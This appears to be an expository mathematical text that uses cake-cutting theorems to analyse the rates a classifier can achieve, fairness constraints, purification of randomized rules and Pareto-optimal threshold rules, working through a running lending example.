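ρ = ∫ d(x) s(x) dμ_X and η = ∫ (1 − d(x)) (1 − s(x)) dμ_X.

Using one randomized rule with probability t and another with probability 1 − t gives a third randomized rule. Both integrals are linear in d, so the third rule's pair of rates is the same mixture of the two original pairs. The set of pairs that randomized rules achieve is therefore convex, whether or not the population has atoms.

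Proving that this set is closed is harder. When the rates of a sequence of rules approach a limit, the rules themselves need not converge. For example, the first rule might accept everyone born in the first half of the year, the second everyone born in the first or third quarter, and later rules might alternate over ever shorter periods. If we treat time of birth as continuous, the decision about a particular person may keep changing forever. But within any fixed part of the year, the accepted share approaches one half, so the natural limit is the rule that accepts everyone with probability 1/2.

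Dvoretzky and colleagues show that we can always find such a limit. They select a subsequence for which the number of accepted people, as a share of the population, converges on every piece in a countable list, and then on every piece that can be built from the list. These limits form a measure that never exceeds the population measure. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, this measure has a density between 0 and 1, which we can use as the acceptance probability d(x) of a new rule. The rates of this rule are the limits we wanted.

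The last step is to remove the randomness. For any achievable pair of rates, the randomized rules with exactly those rates form a convex set. The set is also compact, meaning here that every sequence of its rules has a limit of the kind just described within the set. By the Krein–Milman theorem, a compact convex set has at least one extreme point, a member that is not the midpoint between two different members. We can show that an extreme rule is deterministic if the population has no atoms.

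Suppose that an extreme rule left some decisions to chance. Then for some small ε > 0, there would be a set of people, of positive size, whose acceptance probabilities all lie between ε and 1 − ε. Because there are no atoms, we can split this set into three parts of positive size and change the acceptance probabilities in them by c₁, c₂ and c₃. To keep η and ρ the same, c₁, c₂ and c₃ must satisfy two homogeneous linear equations, which always have a solution where the three are not all zero. We can scale this solution so that no change exceeds ε. Adding the changes to the original rule gives one rule with the required rates, and subtracting them gives another. The original rule is the midpoint of these two, which contradicts the assumption that it was extreme.

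For example, suppose that equal thirds of a population have scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and that a lender accepts everybody with probability 1/2. One solution of the two equations is (1, −2, 1). Adding a quarter of it, (0.25, −0.5, 0.25), changes the acceptance probabilities to 0.75, 0 and 0.75. The rates are still η = ρ = 0.25, but the decision about the middle third is no longer random. Subtracting it instead gives probabilities of 0.25, 1 and 0.25, again with the same rates. An auditor who knew only η and ρ could not tell whether the lender accepted half of the middle third, none of it or all of it.

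Huang handles more labels by induction, first using Lyapunov's theorem to separate the last label's piece from the rest in a way that preserves what is needed for the remaining labels. The same argument then divides the rest among those labels.

Dvoretzky and colleagues remove the randomness in another way. They first prove that every extreme point of the set of results comes from a deterministic rule, even if the population has atoms. In a two-dimensional set, any other point is an average of at most three extreme points, so a lottery among at most three deterministic rules can attain it. In group A, the lender can reach (0.3, 0.45) by using "accept only the high scorers" with probability 0.80, "accept everybody" with probability 0.15 and "reject everybody" with probability 0.05. If there are no atoms, the lender can replace the lottery by splitting each block of people in the right proportions.

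### What each assumption contributes

The proof uses atomlessness only when it splits a set of people into smaller parts. If the lender had to treat each half of group A as a single block and could not use a lottery, it could achieve only the four corners of the parallelogram. These four points form a closed set but not a convex one, which agrees with a remark by Dvoretzky and colleagues that the deterministic set is still closed when there are atoms but may not be convex. Favier and Calders avoid this problem by allowing randomized rules, which make the set of achievable confusion matrices closed and convex for every population.

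The number of measures must be finite because the proof needs more parts than equations. With m measures we split the set into m + 1 parts, so infinitely many measures would require infinitely many parts. The same limitation affects the problem of the Nile, in which a village must divide its land so that each household gets a fixed share of the harvest however high the river floods. Each flood height gives the land a different value measure, so an exact division solves the problem if only finitely many heights are possible.

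Lyapunov found an example in which infinitely many measures make an exact division impossible, and Uhl gives a version of it. The cake is an interval, and there is an infinite family of patterns, each of which colours half of the interval black and half white. For each pattern, there is a player who values only the black parts. One more player values the whole interval by length. If a piece were worth exactly half the cake to all these players, the function equal to 1 inside the piece and −1 outside it would be uncorrelated with every pattern in the family and with the constant function. The family is complete, which means that any such function must be zero almost everywhere. This function is never zero, so no such piece exists.

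Closedness depends on the measures being countably additive, meaning that the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts even when there are infinitely many. A counterexample associated with the Dubins–Spanier theorems uses the positive integers as the cake. The first player values the number k at 2⁻ᵏ, so the whole cake is worth 1. The second player also values the whole cake at 1 but values every finite set at zero. This second measure is not countably additive, because each number is worth zero but all of them together are worth 1.

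If the first player gets the numbers from 1 to k and the second player gets the rest, their total value is (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) + 1. For k = 10 this is about 1.999, and a larger k always gives more. For the total to be 2, the first player would need every number, which would leave the second with nothing. No division is best, because the achievable pairs of values approach (1, 1) but never reach it.

Armstrong and Prikry (1981), in *Liapounoff’s theorem for nonatomic, finitely-additive, bounded, finite-dimensional, vector-valued measures*, prove that measures without atoms have a convex range even if they are only finitely additive, as long as the collection of pieces is rich enough. The integer problem doesn't arise for classifiers, because the standard axioms of probability include countable additivity.

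### Best rules and mixtures

A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum. So any objective that depends continuously on η and ρ, such as accuracy or a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, has a best rule. Otherwise, a theorem about what the best rule looks like might describe a rule that doesn't exist.

The objective must be continuous, and precision is not continuous at the point where the lender rejects everybody. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the lender accepts the top fraction q, its precision is 1 − q/2. Precision rises toward 1 as q shrinks but never reaches it, because precision is undefined at q = 0, where nobody is accepted. Favier and Calders require the measures in their theorems to be continuous.

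The argument also works with a fairness requirement. For two groups, the lender chooses one point in each achievable set. Equal opportunity requires ρ/π to be the same at both points, and the pairs of points that satisfy this equation again form a closed and bounded set. If any pair satisfies the requirement, there is a best rule among those that meet it.

Convexity lets us prove that a rule exists without constructing it. For a classifier, the last Dubins–Spanier result means that if scores vary at all, some rule correctly labels more than half of the people with each true label. Suppose we know a rule with a true positive rate of 0.3 and a true negative rate of 0.9. Accepting everybody gives rates of 1 and 0. If we give this rule a weight of 0.35 in a mixture with the first, the mixture has rates of 0.545 and 0.585, and convexity guarantees that a rule with these rates exists. The same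 method works whenever the two original rates add up to more than 1.

When Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied equalized odds in 2016, they had to prove properties of the set of possible decisions themselves. Favier and Calders point out that these properties follow automatically from cake-cutting theory.

### Exact division between groups

An exact division can have unequal parts. For any share w between 0 and 1, there is a piece that every player values at exactly w times the whole cake. Consider two divisions, one that gives the entire cake to a first recipient and one that gives it all to a second. By convexity, some division achieves the average of these two results with weights w and 1 − w, and the first recipient's piece in that division is worth a share w to every player. Huang applies the same idea to maps to show that a region can be divided into zones of any chosen sizes that all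 have the same average income, however unequal the region is.

To apply the result to fairness, we take four players: the people in group A with positive labels, those in group A with negative labels, and the corresponding two sets in group B. Each player values a piece by the share of that player's set it contains. If these measures are atomless, then for every w between 0 and 1 some deterministic rule accepts exactly a share w of each set. For w = 0.3, for example, the rule accepts 30% of each set.

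| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly accepted (ρ) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Correctly rejected (η) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The rule satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly but, like accepting everybody, provides no information about who will repay. Precision equals the base rate in each group, so predictive parity fails. If w = 0.5, accuracy is 0.5 in both groups, and the rule satisfies every other measure introduced earlier.

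In group A's achievable set, these rules lie on the diagonal from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.6). At w = 0.3, their accuracy is 0.46, while the best rule in the group reaches 0.80. The important quantity is therefore how far above the diagonal a lender can stay while satisfying demographic parity or equalized odds.

The result extends to any finite number of groups, even if they overlap. For example, a lender could accept exactly 30 per cent of the people with each true label in every sex, age band and postcode. The lender would not need to know which groups an applicant belongs to, provided that the measures are still atomless over the other features it uses. For an infinite list of groups, Lyapunov's counterexample shows that such a deterministic rule may not exist.

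Even when an exact division exists, it may be hard to find. If the lender knows that group A consists of two blocks, it can take the share w of each. But in general, Mehra and Psomas (2025) note in *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* that no procedure with a bounded number of queries can find a division in which all n players value every piece at 1/n. A lender willing to use a lottery can avoid the search, because accepting each applicant with probability w gives the same expected rates whatever the scores are.

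## Random decisions, deterministic decisions and people with identical scores

Suppose a lender wants a true positive rate of 0.85 in group A. It can accept all the high scorers and 40 per cent of the low scorers, which gives η = 0.21 and ρ = 0.51. These rates don't determine which low scorers get a loan. The lender could choose them by lot or accept those born in the first 146 days of the year. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year and unrelated to repayment, both rules have the same confusion matrix, but applicants may care a great deal about which one the lender uses.

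### Purification

Purification means replacing a randomized rule by a deterministic one with exactly the same rates. Let dⱼ(x) be the probability that the randomized rule gives label j to someone with features x. In the terminology of Dai and Feinberg, the rule can be purified if there is a division S₁ to Sₙ such that

μᵢ(Sⱼ) = ∫ dⱼ(x) P(y = i | x) dμ_X for all i and j.

The 1951 theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz guarantees such a division when the population has no atoms and the number of labels is finite. We can also purify a randomized rule separately within each group, so the deterministic rule can have the same confusion matrix as the randomized one in every group.

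Many different rules may have the same rates, and some of them are strange. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, accepting only people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the same rates as tossing a fair coin for each person, although it rejects the quarter of applicants with the highest scores.

Edwards (1987), in *On a theorem of Dvoretsky, Wald and Wolfowitz concerning Liapounov measures*, extended the result to a countably infinite list of decisions. With only two true labels, there is also a test for whether a deterministic rule can produce a given table of results, such as the results of a lender who can accept applicants, reject them or refer them to a human. Dai and Feinberg (2010), in *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets*, prove that such a rule exists exactly when the columns of the table add up to the whole population and each column, or sum of columns,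 is the value of some piece. The six-region cake described earlier shows that this test can fail with three true labels.

Purification itself can fail when the possible decisions form a continuum, such as a range of interest rates. *Purification of measure-valued maps* (Loeb and Sun, 2006) gives a counterexample with two measures on the interval from 0 to 1 and decisions between −1 and 1. In a lending example of the same form, scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the lender knows only the applicants' scores. The lender tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower the interest rate of an applicant with score s by s percentage points, so someone with a score of 0.7 gets +0.7 or −0.7.

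Suppose a deterministic rule produced the same distribution of changes as the coin-toss rule among people with each true label. Under the coin-toss rule, 70 per cent of the people who get +0.7 have the positive label, so under the deterministic rule the people who get +0.7 must have an average score of 0.7. Likewise, the people who get any other change must have an average score equal to the size of that change. The sizes of the changes are uniform between 0 and 1, just like the scores, so these averages must vary as much as the scores do. They would vary less if people with different scores got the same change. So everyone with score s, apart from a set of measure zero, must still get +s or −s.

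Let S be the set of scores for which the new rule chooses +s. To match the coin toss, S must make up half of every set of scores. It must therefore make up half of the set of all scores, so its size is 1/2. But it must also make up half of itself, which is possible only if its size is zero, so no such rule exists.

The lender could purify this particular rule if it also knew each applicant's exact time of birth, because it could then split the applicants at every score. Loeb and Sun prove that purification holds even for a continuum of decisions on Loeb spaces, an especially rich class of probability spaces. If the only decisions are "accept" and "reject", this problem doesn't arise, but the assumption that there are no atoms is doubtful.

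### Why real scores have atoms

Favier and Calders point out that scores based on tabular data often have atoms. A form with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a score based on those answers can take at most 1,024 values, even in an infinite population.

A rule that treats each block of people as a unit can produce only a few acceptance rates. In an example from Dai and Feinberg, three blocks have sizes 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. If these are blocks of applicants, a lender can accept only 0, 10, 35, 45, 55, 65, 90 or 100 per cent of the group. If it accepts half of another group, it can't achieve demographic parity without splitting a block.

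Favier and Calders avoid the problem by replacing the population X with the larger cake X × [0, 1). Each point of this cake is a pair (x, u), where x stands for a person's features and u is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The value to label i of the part where x lies in Q and u lies between a and b is

μᵢ(Q × [a, b)) = (b − a) · ∫_Q P(y = i | x) dμ_X.

The number u doesn't affect anyone's probability of having a label, so we can cut even a block of identical people at any height, which means the new cake has no atoms.

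We can think of u as the number on a lottery ticket. If a rule accepts people with features x with probability d(x), we give the positive label all the points with u < d(x). In group A, the tickets below 0.4 in the low-scoring half are worth 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the positive label and 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 to the negative label. Accepting the people with those tickets and all the high scorers gives ρ = 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51 and η = 0.35 − 0.14 = 0.21, as required. With more labels, we divide the tickets at each x into consecutive intervals, one per label. To turn a division back into a rule, we use the fraction of the tickets at x that each label receives as the probability of assigning that label.

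This device makes the cake-cutting theorems apply, but the lender still has to run a lottery. The expected rates in the confusion matrix are the same whether applicants draw separate tickets or share one. If 1,000 low scorers each draw their own ticket, the lender will accept about 400 of them. If they all share one, it will accept all 1,000 with probability 0.4 and none with probability 0.6.

### Straight edges on the achievable set

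Favier and Calders state in a lemma that the distribution of scores has atoms if and only if the boundary of the achievable set has straight edges. If a Pareto-optimal rule's rates lie strictly between the ends of a straight edge, the rule either is random or treats some people with the same score differently.

In group A, one edge runs from (0.35, 0.45), where the lender accepts only the high scorers, to (0, 0.6), where it accepts everybody. The lender's target of (0.21, 0.51) is between these two points on the edge, so it has to accept some low scorers and reject others. This is because 3η + 7ρ equals 4.2 everywhere on the edge, and no rule exceeds that. A high scorer contributes 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 per unit of population if accepted but only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 if rejected, so any rule on the edge must accept all the high scorers. A low scorer contributes 2.1 either way. To reach ρ = 0.51, the lender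 must therefore accept exactly 40 per cent of the low scorers, although their scores are identical. Favier and Calders note that one could regard this as a stronger form of cherry-picking.

An edge also shows the score and size of the block that produces it. A block with score s produces an edge of slope −s/(1 − s), which is −3/7 for s = 0.3. This edge's horizontal and vertical extents, 0.35 and 0.15, add up to the block's size, 0.5. The gap in scores between 0.3 and 0.9 produces the corner at (0.35, 0.45).

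If scores are uniform instead, a lender that accepts everyone above a cut-off t gets η = t − t²/2 and ρ = (1 − t²)/2. As t varies, the point (η, ρ) traces a smooth curve with no straight edges, and a deterministic cut-off reaches every point on it.

### When the atoms are small

A lender that keeps blocks whole may not lose much if the blocks are small. Let α be the largest value that any block has for any label, and let n be the number of labels. Allaart's *A Sharp Non-Convexity Bound for Partition Ranges of Vector Measures with Atoms* proves that for any randomized rule, some rule that keeps blocks whole has a correct-decision rate within α(n − 1)/n of the randomized rule's on every label. For two labels, the maximum gap is α/2.

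In group A, α is 0.45, so the bound is 0.225. The gap reaches this bound when a randomized rule accepts half the high scorers and nobody else, which gives (η, ρ) = (0.375, 0.225). The nearest results from accepting or rejecting whole blocks are (0.4, 0) and (0.35, 0.45), and both miss ρ by 0.225. If no block held more than 1 per cent of the group, the lender could get within half a percentage point of any target for η and ρ.

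Allaart's proof uses a lemma of Shapley and Folkman, which implies that at most n blocks need splitting. With two labels, a lender can therefore reach any achievable pair of rates for a group by splitting at most two blocks, even if there are thousands of blocks.

Elton and Hill (1987), in *A generalization of Lyapounov's convexity theorem to measures with atoms*, had proved a similar bound for single pieces. With n measures, the values of a single piece can come within αn/2 of any target achievable by splitting atoms. When α = 0, this is Lyapunov's theorem. A rule that accepts 30 per cent of the people with each true label in groups A and B involves four measures, one for each combination of group and true label. If no block contains more than 1 per cent of any of these four sets of people, then by the bound some deterministic rule accepts between 28 and 32 per cent of each set.

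In *Partitioning General Probability Measures*, Hill (1987) considers a cake that is worth 1 to each of n players and has no atom worth more than α to any of them. The paper shows that some division gives every player at least Vₙ(α), where Vₙ is an explicit function that never increases with α, and that no higher guarantee is possible. For a classifier with two labels, some deterministic rule therefore has true positive and true negative rates of at least V₂(α).

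The guarantee is hardest to improve on when everyone has the same score, because each block then has the same value for both labels. With three equal blocks, any rule that doesn't split them leaves one of the two rates at 1/3 or lower, whereas a coin toss gives 1/2 for both.

Hill's function has to cover every case in which the largest atom is worth α or less. Li, Moulin and colleagues (2023), in *On Hill's Worst-Case Guarantee for Indivisible Bads*, calculated what two players can count on when the largest atom is worth exactly α. Their formula gives these values:

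| Largest atom | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 0.4375 |
| 1/5 | 0.40 |
| 1/100 | 0.495 |

A larger atom doesn't always make an even split harder. An atom worth exactly half the cake balances everything else, while five equal atoms can only be split two against three, into 0.4 and 0.6. When the largest atom is worth 1/4, the worst case is one atom worth 0.25 and four worth 0.1875 each, which divide at best into 0.4375 and 0.5625.

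Li, Li and Liu (2026), in *Exact Hill's Shares Are Simultaneous Guarantees*, prove that when three or more players divide chores rather than goods, one allocation can keep every player's burden within the exact limit that corresponds to the size of that player's worst chore. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding this allocation.

### Similar people, different decisions

All these bounds concern rates, and say nothing about how a rule treats two particular people. Individual fairness, an idea from Dwork and colleagues (2012), requires a rule to treat similar people similarly. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, use a version with two constants, written here as L and β:

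|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) + β.

Here f(x) is the probability that the rule accepts someone with features x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1. Smaller constants make the fairness condition stricter. With β = 1, every rule satisfies the condition, since two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

Suppose we measure distance by the difference in scores. Under the lender's lottery, every low scorer in group A has a 0.4 chance of acceptance and every high scorer is certain to be accepted, so a difference of 0.6 in score corresponds to a difference of 0.6 in probability. The lottery therefore satisfies individual fairness with L = 1 and β = 0. The birthday rule has the same confusion matrix, but it accepts some low scorers and rejects others at distance zero from them, so it violates the condition for every L and every β below 1.

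A rule can violate individual fairness without splitting a block. If scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, any cut-off separates people whose scores are almost equal. The most accurate rule accepts everyone with a score above 0.5 and is right 75 per cent of the time. With L = 1 and β = 0, a lender can do no better than accept people with probability equal to their score, which is right about 67 per cent of the time. With L = 4, it can raise the probability steadily from 0 at a score of 0.375 to 1 at a score of 0.625, which is right 74.5 per cent of the time. A moderate degree of individual fairness therefore reduces accuracy very little here.

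### Fixing the lottery in advance

One drawback of lotteries, as Wu and colleagues note, is that the same person may get different decisions on different occasions. A low scorer who can apply five times, with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance each time, has a 92 per cent chance of being accepted at least once. To prevent this, a lender can draw one deterministic rule at random from a family of rules and use it for everybody. For such a family, individual fairness limits the probability that the drawn rule treats x and x′ differently.

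Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan proposed a method of this kind in 2019. It computes a ticket from each applicant's features with a randomly chosen hash function, which turns data into apparently random numbers. The same applicant always gets the same ticket, and if the hash function spreads people widely, the overall rates stay close to those of the original lottery. But similar people get unrelated tickets, and Wu and colleagues prove that the result can be almost as unfair as possible. In their example, any number of people are very close together, and half have an acceptance probability slightly above 1/2 while the rest have one slightly below. The original lottery satisfies individual fairness with L = 1 and β = 0. After hashing, any two people get different decisions about half the time, as if the lender had tossed a coin for each of them.

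If all applicants share a single ticket r, and the lender accepts those with f(x) ≥ r, two people get different decisions only when r falls between their acceptance probabilities. This preserves L and β exactly, but the overall rates can vary widely between draws. For group A, the lender ends up at (0, 0.6) with probability 0.4 and at (0.35, 0.45) with probability 0.6. These average to the target of (0.21, 0.51), but the true positive rate in any one draw is either 1 or 0.75, not 0.85.

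Wu and colleagues also prove a limit for every finite family of deterministic rules on a convex feature space. If at least one rule in the family accepts some people and rejects others, β must be at least 1 divided by the number of rules. The lender may draw that rule, and people arbitrarily close together fall on opposite sides of its boundary. For a single fixed rule, the limit is β = 1, which gives no protection.

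Their compromise is to let similar people share tickets. It uses a locality-sensitive hash, which puts two people in different buckets with probability d(x, x′). Everyone in a bucket has the same ticket, and different buckets have unrelated tickets. If f(x) ≤ f(x′), two people in different buckets get different decisions with probability

f(x)(1 − f(x′)) + f(x′)(1 − f(x)) = |f(x) − f(x′)| + 2f(x)(1 − f(x′)),

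while two people in the same bucket do so with probability |f(x) − f(x′)|. Sorting people into buckets therefore adds 2f(x)(1 − f(x′)) · d(x, x′) to the original difference. The added factor is never more than 1/2, so L rises by at most 1/2, and β rises only by a small rounding error.

For two applicants at distance 0.05 who each have a 0.4 chance of acceptance, the methods compare as follows:

| Tickets | Chance of different decisions | Overall rates |
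|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tickets | 0.48 | stable if the hash spreads people widely |
| One ticket for everybody | 0 | may vary widely |
| One ticket per bucket | 0.024 | stable if people fill many buckets evenly |

The guarantee for a whole population is weaker. Wu and colleagues consider a lottery with L = 1, β = 0 and 500 possible ticket values. With probability at least 3/4, the drawn rule gives the same decision to both people in at least 76 per cent of the pairs within distance 0.05. The method also requires a distance for which a locality-sensitive hash exists, and somebody has to decide which differences between people should count.

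It also doesn't help with atoms, which are groups of people with identical features. People in the same atom are at distance zero and always share a bucket, so the lender accepts all of them or none. If group A's low scorers have identical records, no deterministic rule based on those records can reach (0.21, 0.51). The lender needs either a separate random draw for each applicant or another feature unrelated to repayment, such as a birthday.

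More recent work keeps the randomness. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) studies applicants who can raise their scores at a cost. With a fixed cut-off, an applicant just within reach of it incurs the cost and qualifies, while one just out of reach incurs no cost and is rejected, so nearly identical people face different outcomes and costs. Zuo and Khalili prove that, if any change in features changes the score at least proportionally, a fixed cut-off that some applicants cannot reach violates individual fairness in both outcomes and costs, however large L is.

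A random cut-off solves the problem if its probability density stays within a certain limit. When the score is the only feature, the limit for fair outcomes is L itself. With L = 4, the lender has to spread the cut-off over a range of at least 0.25, the width of the ramp from 0.375 to 0.625 above. Zuo and Khalili use linear programming to find an approximately optimal distribution of cut-offs, and the program remains linear when they add a demographic parity constraint.

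## Why efficient divisions are threshold rules

When Weinstein and Zeckhauser divided six goods among three people, they found that A should get a good only if A valued it at least 1.5 times as much as either B or C did, while B's and C's values could be compared directly. This is equivalent to dividing all of A's values by 1.5 and then giving each good to the person with the highest value for it.

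| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's value divided by 1.5 | 13.3 | 60 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 20 | 40 |
| B's value | 20 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| C's value | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

The ties, for goods 1 and 2, are the two goods that the players shared by lottery.

Weller's theorem generalizes this. A division is Pareto-optimal exactly when there is a number wᵢ for each player i such that every point x of the cake goes to a player for whom

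P(y = i | x) / wᵢ

is largest. If several players tie, any of them may have the point. A higher wᵢ makes it harder for player i to win. One set of numbers is usually enough, but some extreme divisions need an infinite sequence of them.

Favier and Calders scale the numbers to add up to 1, so w is itself a point in the simplex. In the example, w is (3/7, 2/7, 2/7). Three straight lines from w to the sides divide the triangle into three regions, one at each corner, and each player gets the goods in the region at their corner.

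The name "Weller's theorem" can cause confusion because it is used for two results. Favier and Calders use it for the test of efficiency above. Barbanel, in *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, presents three such tests, one based on "an idea of Dietrich Weller". *Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2020) instead uses the name for the main result of Weller (1985), *Fair division of a measurable space*, which is that some division is both Pareto-optimal and envy-free. In Alice and George's cake, for instance, Alice can have the lemon and anything from one third to five sixths of the chocolate. For a classifier, the result means that some efficient rule makes the correct decision at least as often as any other decision for the people with each true label.

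### From a supporting line to a cut-off

With two labels, the core of the theorem follows from the convexity of the achievable set. Suppose that a rule with rates (η*, ρ*) is Pareto-optimal. Then no achievable point lies above and to the right of (η*, ρ*). The points that do lie there form a convex set too, and two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them. This line passes through (η*, ρ*), with the whole achievable set on one side, and mathematicians call it a supporting line. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region above and to the right. So there are weights a and b, neither of them negative and not both zero, such that

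aη + bρ ≤ aη* + bρ* for every achievable (η, ρ).

An efficient rule therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the two rates. We can maximize this sum one person at a time. Someone with score s adds a(1 − s) to it if the lender rejects them and bs if the lender accepts them. The lender should accept when bs is larger, which means when

s > a/(a + b).

If we scale the weights so that a + b = 1, the cut-off is t = a. Any rule that maximizes the sum must accept everyone above t and reject everyone below it, except for a set of people of measure zero.

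Conversely, every threshold rule with t strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto-optimal, because it maximizes tη + (1 − t)ρ. Both weights are positive, so a rule that did better on one rate and no worse on the other would have a larger sum.

The cut-off depends on the relative weight of the two errors. A lender that earns 1 on a good loan and loses 4 on a bad one should accept people with scores above 4/5. A lender that only wants to maximize correct decisions gives both errors the same weight and uses a cut-off of 1/2.

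With more labels, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Each label i has a weight aᵢ, and each person gets a label for which aᵢ · P(y = i | x) is largest. The numbers wᵢ in Weller's theorem are proportional to 1/aᵢ.

*Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios* proves that every envy-free division of a cake into connected pieces is Pareto-optimal if the ratio of any two players' values rises steadily from one end of the cake to the other. A population sorted by score s is such a cake, with its two labels as the players, because the odds s/(1 − s) rise with s. Dividing it into two connected pieces takes a single cut, which is a threshold rule if the division is envy-free.

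### Cut-offs of 0 and 1

The argument has a gap when one of the weights is zero. Suppose that 10 per cent of a group are certain to repay and the other 90 per cent have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A lender that cares only about avoiding bad loans gives ρ no weight. It rejects everyone whose score is below 1, which gives η = 0.45, the maximum. The people who are certain to repay make no difference to η, so the lender can accept all, some or none of them. These choices form a vertical edge from (0.45, 0) to (0.45, 0.10). Every point on the edge maximizes the lender's weighted sum, but only the top one is Pareto-optimal.

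Requiring positive weights would exclude the inefficient rules that zero weights let in, but it would also exclude an efficient one. With any t below 1, the lender accepts some people with scores between t and 1, so η is below 0.45.

Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, describe this problem for closed convex sets in general and solve it by maximizing in rounds. In the example, the lender first maximizes η alone and then, among the rules that tie, maximizes a sum with positive weights on both rates, which selects the point (0.45, 0.10). Che, Kim and colleagues prove that a result is Pareto-optimal exactly when it remains among the maximizers in every round of some series in which no weight is negative and the last round's weights are all positive. With n players, n rounds are enough.

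Weller's theorem uses a sequence of weights instead. The lender can raise its cut-off towards 1:

| Cut-off | η | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4455 | 0.1855 |
| 0.99 | 0.44996 | 0.1090 |
| 0.999 | 0.4499996 | 0.1009 |
| Limit | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Every rule in the sequence accepts the people who are certain to repay, and everyone else eventually falls below the cut-off, so the limit rule accepts only those who are certain to repay.

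With more players, extreme weights sort them into tiers. The top tier gets everything that any of its members values, and each lower tier gets only what is worthless to all the tiers above it. Barbanel shows that hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, can replace this step-by-step procedure. In the lending example, an infinitely small weight on ρ would break ties without outweighing a real loss in η.

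None of this is necessary if there are only finitely many kinds of people. The achievable set is then a polygon, or a polyhedron if there are more labels. By another result of Che and colleagues, every Pareto-optimal point of such a set maximizes some sum with strictly positive weights. The problem in the example arises because some scores are arbitrarily close to 1.

For two labels, Favier and Calders state the complete result as a corollary of Weller's theorem. A rule is Pareto-optimal if and only if there is a cut-off t from 0 to 1 such that, apart from a set of people of measure zero:

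- it accepts everyone with a score above t and rejects everyone with a score below t;
- if t is strictly between 0 and 1, it may treat people with a score of exactly t in any way, including at random;
- if t = 1, it accepts everyone with a score of exactly 1, and if t = 0, it rejects everyone with a score of exactly 0.

The last condition rules out waste. Someone with a score of 1 is worth nothing to the negative label, just as the lemon is worth nothing to George.

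### When nobody's label is certain

Favier and Calders say that a classification problem has aleatoric uncertainty if every label has a positive probability for almost everyone. With two labels, this means that almost nobody has a score of exactly 0 or 1. The uncertainty is in the outcome itself, so it would remain even if the lender knew every score.

In cake-cutting terms, the players agree about which pieces are worthless, so Weller's theorem takes a simpler form. *Two Applications of a Theorem of Dvoretsky, Wald, and Wolfovitz to Cake Division* (Barbanel and Zwicker, 1997) states this form, in which a division is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes some weighted average of the players' values. This holds even when a weight is zero. A lender that gives ρ no weight has to reject everybody, since each acceptance lowers the weighted average, and rejecting everybody is Pareto-optimal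 when nobody is certain to repay.

Aleatoric uncertainty also implies that if a rule is not Pareto-optimal, there is some ε > 0 such that the lender can raise η and ρ at the same time, each by any amount from 0 to ε.

To see why, take an inefficient rule and a better one. Under the better rule, at least one label has a surplus, meaning that its piece is worth more to it than under the original rule. Choose a label j, take from every other label a part of its piece worth exactly its surplus, and give these parts to j. The other labels return to their original values. Each part is worth something to j, because no label has probability zero, so j has strictly more than under the original rule. The same works for any choice of j. By convexity, every mixture of these results is achievable, and the mixtures include all sufficiently small combinations of gains.

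Tossing a coin for everyone in group A gives (η, ρ) = (0.2, 0.3). Accepting only the high scorers gives (0.35, 0.45), which is 0.15 higher on each rate. If the lender then rejects a third of the high scorers, ρ returns to its coin-toss value of 0.3 and η rises to about 0.367. If it instead accepts all the high scorers and three sevenths of the low scorers, η returns to 0.2 and ρ rises to about 0.514. The lender can therefore take the whole improvement in either rate or split it between them.

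This fails if some labels are certain. In the group where 10 per cent of people are sure to repay, rejecting everybody gives (0.45, 0). The lender can then raise ρ without lowering η, which is already at its maximum.

The same result shows that two definitions of efficiency agree under aleatoric uncertainty. Weller called a division Pareto-optimal if no other division gives every player strictly more, which is a weaker requirement than the usual one. With aleatoric uncertainty, any division that fails the usual requirement can be changed so that every player gains, so it also fails Weller's.

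### The frontier and the ROC curve

We can trace the frontier by starting with a rule that rejects everybody and lowering the cut-off. Accepting a small share w of people with score s raises ρ by ws and lowers η by w(1 − s), so the slope is −s/(1 − s), as given earlier. This is the negative of the odds that a person with that score has the positive label.

For group A the frontier has two edges:

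- Accepting the high scorers moves the lender from (0.4, 0) to (0.35, 0.45). The slope is 0.45/(−0.05) = −9, and the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9.
- Accepting the low scorers as well moves it from (0.35, 0.45) to (0, 0.6). The slope is 0.15/(−0.35) = −3/7, and the odds are 0.3/0.7 = 3/7.

A supporting line for the cut-off t has slope −t/(1 − t). At the corner between the two edges, every line with a slope from −9 to −3/7 supports the set, so every cut-off between 0.3 and 0.9 produces the same rule. The lender makes the same loans whether it considers a bad loan half as costly as a missed good one (t = 1/3) or four times as costly (t = 0.8).

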